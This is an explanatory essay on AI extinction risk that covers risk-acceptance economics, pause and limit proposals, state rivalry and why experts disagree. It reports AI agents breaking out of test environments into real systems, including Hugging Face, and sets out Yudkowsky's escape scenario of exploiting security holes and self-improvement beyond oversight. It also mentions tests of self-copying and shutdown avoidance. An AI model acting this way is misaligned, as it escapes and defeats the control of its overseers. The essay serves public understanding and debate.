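In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his first model, each year of running advanced AI raises incomes by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The expected loss in the first year is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so running the AI is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and people should switch the AI off at once.

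As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop taking the risk when a year is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, this takes 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling of income halves the distance to it, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent chance of extinction.

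Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. These are the highest chances of extinction it accepts:

| Effect of doubling income | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds about the same each time | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Halves the distance to a ceiling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Covers three quarters of the distance | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

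If well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, but living 200 years instead of 100 changes it a great deal. Disease and extinction both take away years of life, so curing disease can make up for a risk of extinction. Two people with the same attitude to risk may therefore disagree mainly about whether AI would cure ageing.

When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because later generations live longer too. This seems to contradict the argument from the million years because the model only compares having AI now with never having it. If people could have the same medicine ten years later at a lower risk, waiting would again look better. Jones acknowledges leaving this option out.

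In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much reducing the risk is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Even someone who would accept Bostrom's gamble therefore has good reason to spend money on reducing the risk.

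### Gambling with other people's lives

A heart patient chooses the operation, but nobody has asked the eight billion people who would share the risk of superintelligence. Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. If three people in a hundred lived 1,400 years and the other 97 died at once, average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Hardly anyone would think this made the deaths acceptable. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI, including Bostrom's paper, "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

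Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. In his formula, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. If the older person decides for both, the younger one faces a risk of nearly 50 percent, which they would have refused.

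Defenders of speed can reply that the people who die during a delay didn't agree to it either. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. But most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and superintelligence might not have saved all of these people. The objection about consent is strongest against a company that takes the risk on its own authority. A democratic decision would partly answer it, but children and people in other countries would have no vote.

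### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics are more concerned with the effects of talking about the danger than with its size. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which said that doomsday talk encourages countries to race and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru distrusts warnings from people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather work on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy.

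Swoboda and his colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives executives more influence over policy, lets companies turn attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. Second, these effects draw attention away from the harms AI does today.

They find little evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries have also long had influence, and they usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Attention to one kind of harm also doesn't have to reduce attention to another, and interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while worry about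 extinction spread.

This is a good answer to the claim that present harms are now ignored. It doesn't show that they get as much attention as they would have otherwise, and Swoboda and his colleagues accept that some measures compete. Cleaning biased training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Even if the distraction were real, it would be a reason to divide money and attention differently, but it wouldn't change the chance of extinction.

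### Pause, prohibit, limit or accelerate

Irving has called for a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. In a statement published in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

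On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a middle course. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but that its capability relative to people should be limited. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The reason, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

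In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that stopping superintelligence might take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In a marked change, Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger on its own, because two models that predict text equally well may have very different goals, tools and access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be,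 who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, oppose limits partly because of the deaths that delay would cause. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cost lives. Bostrom, who does not oppose every pause, lists ways in which one could make the world less safe:

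- It could come too early, achieve nothing and discredit a later pause that was needed.
- It could exempt the military, or drive the work to less careful countries.
- Chips and algorithms could go on improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Enforcing it could require a system of control that outlasts the danger.

These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they count more against a long ban than against a short halt near the dangerous stage. Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most.

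### The race between states

Another argument against limits is that they would let a rival country win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and reply that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because nobody can count an AI's abilities the way they count missiles, and a country might strike first if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. And both countries might neglect safety and lose control to the AI.

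An invented example shows how the third danger can outweigh the benefit of winning. Suppose an American government values winning at 100, a Chinese victory at 50 and loss of control at zero. Without a race, each side has an even chance of being first and the risk of losing control is 10 percent, so the expected value is 67.5. Racing raises America's chance of being first to 70 percent. If it also raises the risk of losing control to 30 percent, the expected value falls to 59.5. Racing is worthwhile only if that risk stays below about 21 percent. A government that valued a Chinese victory at zero would still gain by racing at the 30 percent risk, so the choice depends on how bad the government thinks defeat would be.

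Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety both alone and with other countries. If the two countries do end up in a close race, Bostrom suggests they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

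## How people changed their minds and why they still disagree

People's values can explain how much danger they would accept, but not how much they think there is. People who have worked on AI for decades disagree about the level of danger too, and some have changed their minds since 2023. Critics often attribute such views to money, friends or temperament. Those explanations address what caused the belief, while the believer's own reasons are claims about AI that other people can check.

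### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The improvement in language models in 2022 and 2023 alarmed Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". For most of his career he had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. Early in 2023 he began to suspect that digital machines already learned in a better way than the brain does. Many copies of one model can each study something different and then combine what they have learned, because they have the same internal connections. He told the BBC that the copies "share their knowledge instantly", as if 10,000 people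 knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

People have to use words to pass on what they know. In lectures, Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while two copies of a large model can exchange changes to a trillion connections. He was also struck that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though he estimated that it had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

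This is a reason to expect machines to overtake people, perhaps soon, but it doesn't show what goals they would have. Hinton's worry about control rests on a further point, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. On BBC radio in December 2024, he said the only example he knew of was a baby controlling its mother, and that evolution had put a lot of work into making that possible.

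Bengio's change of mind began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In spring 2023 he told the BBC, about his life's work, "You could say I feel lost." That July he told the US Senate that researchers who once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, himself among them, now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. He did not think anyone knew how to make such a system safe, and there was now less time to find out. He had known the arguments for years, and he has explained his earlier calm by saying that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might do harm.

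LeCun's timeline did not shorten in the same way, because he did not think language models were close to human intelligence. In May 2024 he wrote that people needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat before they worried urgently about controlling superintelligence. The comparison now looks wrong for mathematics, though LeCun was thinking of the physical world. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He expects slow progress on many separate abilities, and he expects engineers to improve the safeguards along the way, as they did with jet engines. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

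The jet engine is a good comparison for AI if early failures are small enough to learn from. Engineers could redesign an engine after it failed, but Hinton and Bengio fear an AI failure that nobody could correct.

Hinton and LeCun are closer on remedies. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, which was to build AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. They disagree mostly about whether engineers will manage this in time.

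Critics of LeCun point out that he worked for Meta for years and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Neither remark helps to judge whether progress will be gradual.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people to test whether such disagreements arise because the two sides have not listened to each other. It published the results in 2024. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking by video. Each group had to look for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change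 its mind.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Hardly anyone moved towards the other side because of its arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those attributed the change to the attention the danger had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why so few were persuaded.

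Near-term forecasts explained little of the gap. One of the best questions anyone found was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude before 2030 that an AI could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that a forecaster's current estimate should already equal the average of the estimates they might hold after a test, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster at 25 percent sees a one-in-five chance of a result that would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent. The opposite result must then raise it to 29.7 percent. A test can therefore be expected to bring two people closer together only if they expect different results from it, and these two groups often had similar expectations for the next few years.

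They disagreed about what would happen later. The institute names four main points:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed people at everything that matters;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond.

These are close to the premises of the argument for danger, so the participants were arguing about the right things. But they had different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

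The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, as the last row of the table shows. That question covered extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The question about 2100 covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A permanent loss of control would not have counted if people lived comfortably under machines that nobody could ever remove. Some sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

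Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks it was informative mainly because, if people the participants trust changed their minds, that would be a sign of important new evidence. But participants could also be following their friends, and the project could not separate the two explanations. It had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would respond to eight weeks of argument.

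### What AI experts have heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were the average ratings:

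| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that an off switch would work and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted human-level AI sooner. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic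 risks.

Many respondents did not know the theory behind the worry. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 4, or had only heard the name, and 33 percent were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but this does not fit the detailed results.) The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that explanations of AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

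That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to learn them, and the roughly ten safety researchers need them for their jobs. A sceptic could point to a second result, that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Ignorance may explain why some experts dismiss the danger, but the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics are better evidence that it doesn't explain every case. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the other side's case, and finished with almost exactly the same views.

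### Finding the first point of conflict

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find the step in the argument at which optimists and pessimists start to disagree. They used 463 transcripts from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many of the best-known people on both sides. Two language models separately broke each argument into premises, adding those the speaker had left unstated, and a third model reconciled the two versions. The models then compared every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one and identified the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted.

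Pairing each of the 26 optimistic arguments with each of the 43 pessimistic ones gives 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. The first conflict was about what causes what in 37 percent of those, about a forecast in 27 percent, and about values in only about 1 percent. Truong and colleagues trace most of the causal disputes to whether AI is something people design, and so can control, or something that emerges from training with properties nobody planned. Field's two clusters divide over nearly the same question.

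It is easy to read too much into the figure for values. The guests were discussing whether AI would destroy humanity, and nearly all of them would agree that this is bad. The models had to supply more than 90 percent of the moral premises. A dispute about whether to accept a 10 percent risk for the sake of longer lives would hardly show up in such data, because it begins after two people have agreed on the risk. The 1,072 disagreements are also not independent, since a single optimistic argument can appear in up to 43 of them.

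A revised version from September 2026 applies the method to Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. In the models' paraphrase, Andreessen calls the fear of extinction unfounded for two separate reasons. He argues that it is closer to religion than to science because it leads to no prediction that could turn out false. He also considers it contradictory, since it requires machines that are able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule would derail them.

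Yudkowsky answers that companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would look for security holes instead of asking people to let it out, since asking is slow and might alert them. It could then improve itself on other computers, where nobody was watching, until it was able to kill everyone.

Truong and colleagues find that the two men's opposite forecasts follow from earlier disagreements about whether such a story can be tested and whether it is coherent. The two men are partly arguing about what should count as evidence.

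Andreessen's charge of contradiction is the weaker of his two reasons, because it fails if the orthogonality thesis is true and a brilliant machine can have a pointless goal. His complaint about testing is partly right, because nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that confirmed the last step, from escape to extinction. But the earlier steps can be tested, and OpenAI's agents took one of them when they broke into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky's forecast could still be wrong, since those agents did not go on to improve themselves in secret.

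### The resignation of September 2026

These arguments had stayed mostly among specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff softened this when speaking to the press.

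Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, and said he was leaving the industry altogether.

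Evan Hubinger replied within a day that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He and Coxon agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about whether to work at Anthropic.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The public had some reason to be receptive, because that summer both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On Wednesday 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board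 the same day, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

Some of the reaction was personal. By 10 September, Marcus was objecting to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and to a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. The following week, senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The officials' critics saw the attack as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

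### Was it marketing?

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. Suspicion of fear marketing is reasonable in general, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful and Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible company.

The theory that the warnings are marketing fits Coxon and Hubinger badly. Coxon had given up his job and was telling the public that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. Hubinger was telling possible investors that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem. A marketing department would have left out these admissions and talked only about how powerful the technology is. LeCun, who has no sympathy with the warnings, calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Forlini relates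 that the *Financial Times* found some staff at leading AI companies and the AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun sees this as paranoia. Whether or not he is right, people who seek counselling over such fears are probably sincere.

Marcus makes a more careful version of this complaint. He accepts that the insiders are sincere, but argues that a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each round of warnings. However, the success of the companies' products explains much of that investment. If he is right about the effect, people should think harder about how they give warnings, but the warnings could still be true.

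### Was it effective altruism?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Much of its money goes to things like malaria nets, and some goes to reducing existential risk. LeCun calls the movement "super toxic" and stresses its ties to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

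Critics on the left and right object to effective altruism for different reasons. Donald Trump has denounced it for its gloom about AI. Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks its other excesses are far worse, and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their wealth and power. Olvera (2026), writing from inside the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, replies that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

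The effective altruism movement has influenced this debate. Open Philanthropy paid for both Carlsmith's report and the forecasting project, and the movement helped to find that project's concerned participants. This influence probably explains a good deal about who works on AI safety and which arguments they know best, but it can't explain the worry as a whole. Turing, Wiener and Good were worried decades before the movement existed, and Hinton and Bengio became worried late, after long careers in ordinary AI research. If only effective altruists took the danger seriously, the large AI Impacts survey would have produced much lower estimates of the risk.

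### Is it a story the industry tells about itself?

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the fear as part of a myth. He argues that technology companies have drawn on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on the public's awe of brilliant inventors. The companies present progress as a law of nature and AI as the product of genius so great that it must be dangerous. He thinks they now believe this themselves. He objects to the whole framing of the subject, so a lower estimate of the risk would not satisfy him.

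This helps to explain why a junior researcher's posts drew so much attention even though, as he notes, their claims were old. It also identifies the mistake of treating people who build AI as authorities on everything AI might do. But Hubinger was talking about his own job when he said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and few people are better placed to say so.

The fear of superintelligent AI came before the products it was supposedly invented to promote. Wiener had no AI company to promote, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the modern case before today's leading companies had anything to sell. LeCun has spent years near the top of the industry without coming to share that fear.

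### What motives can show

People on both sides have interests that fit their views. Andreessen invests in technology, LeCun has a company to build, and the Trump administration wants to beat China. Safety researchers would have less work if the danger were small, and by Marcus's estimate their cause has attracted close to a billion dollars. In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, and safety researchers were the least likely. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could people choosing jobs that fit what they already believed.

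Someone with a financial interest in a claim may still be right, and others can check the claim if they can see the evidence or reasoning behind it. For example, a critic can examine LeCun's comparison with jet engines without knowing anything about his income. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word, as they do with Hubinger's estimate, so it is fair to ask what he stood to gain or lose by publishing it.
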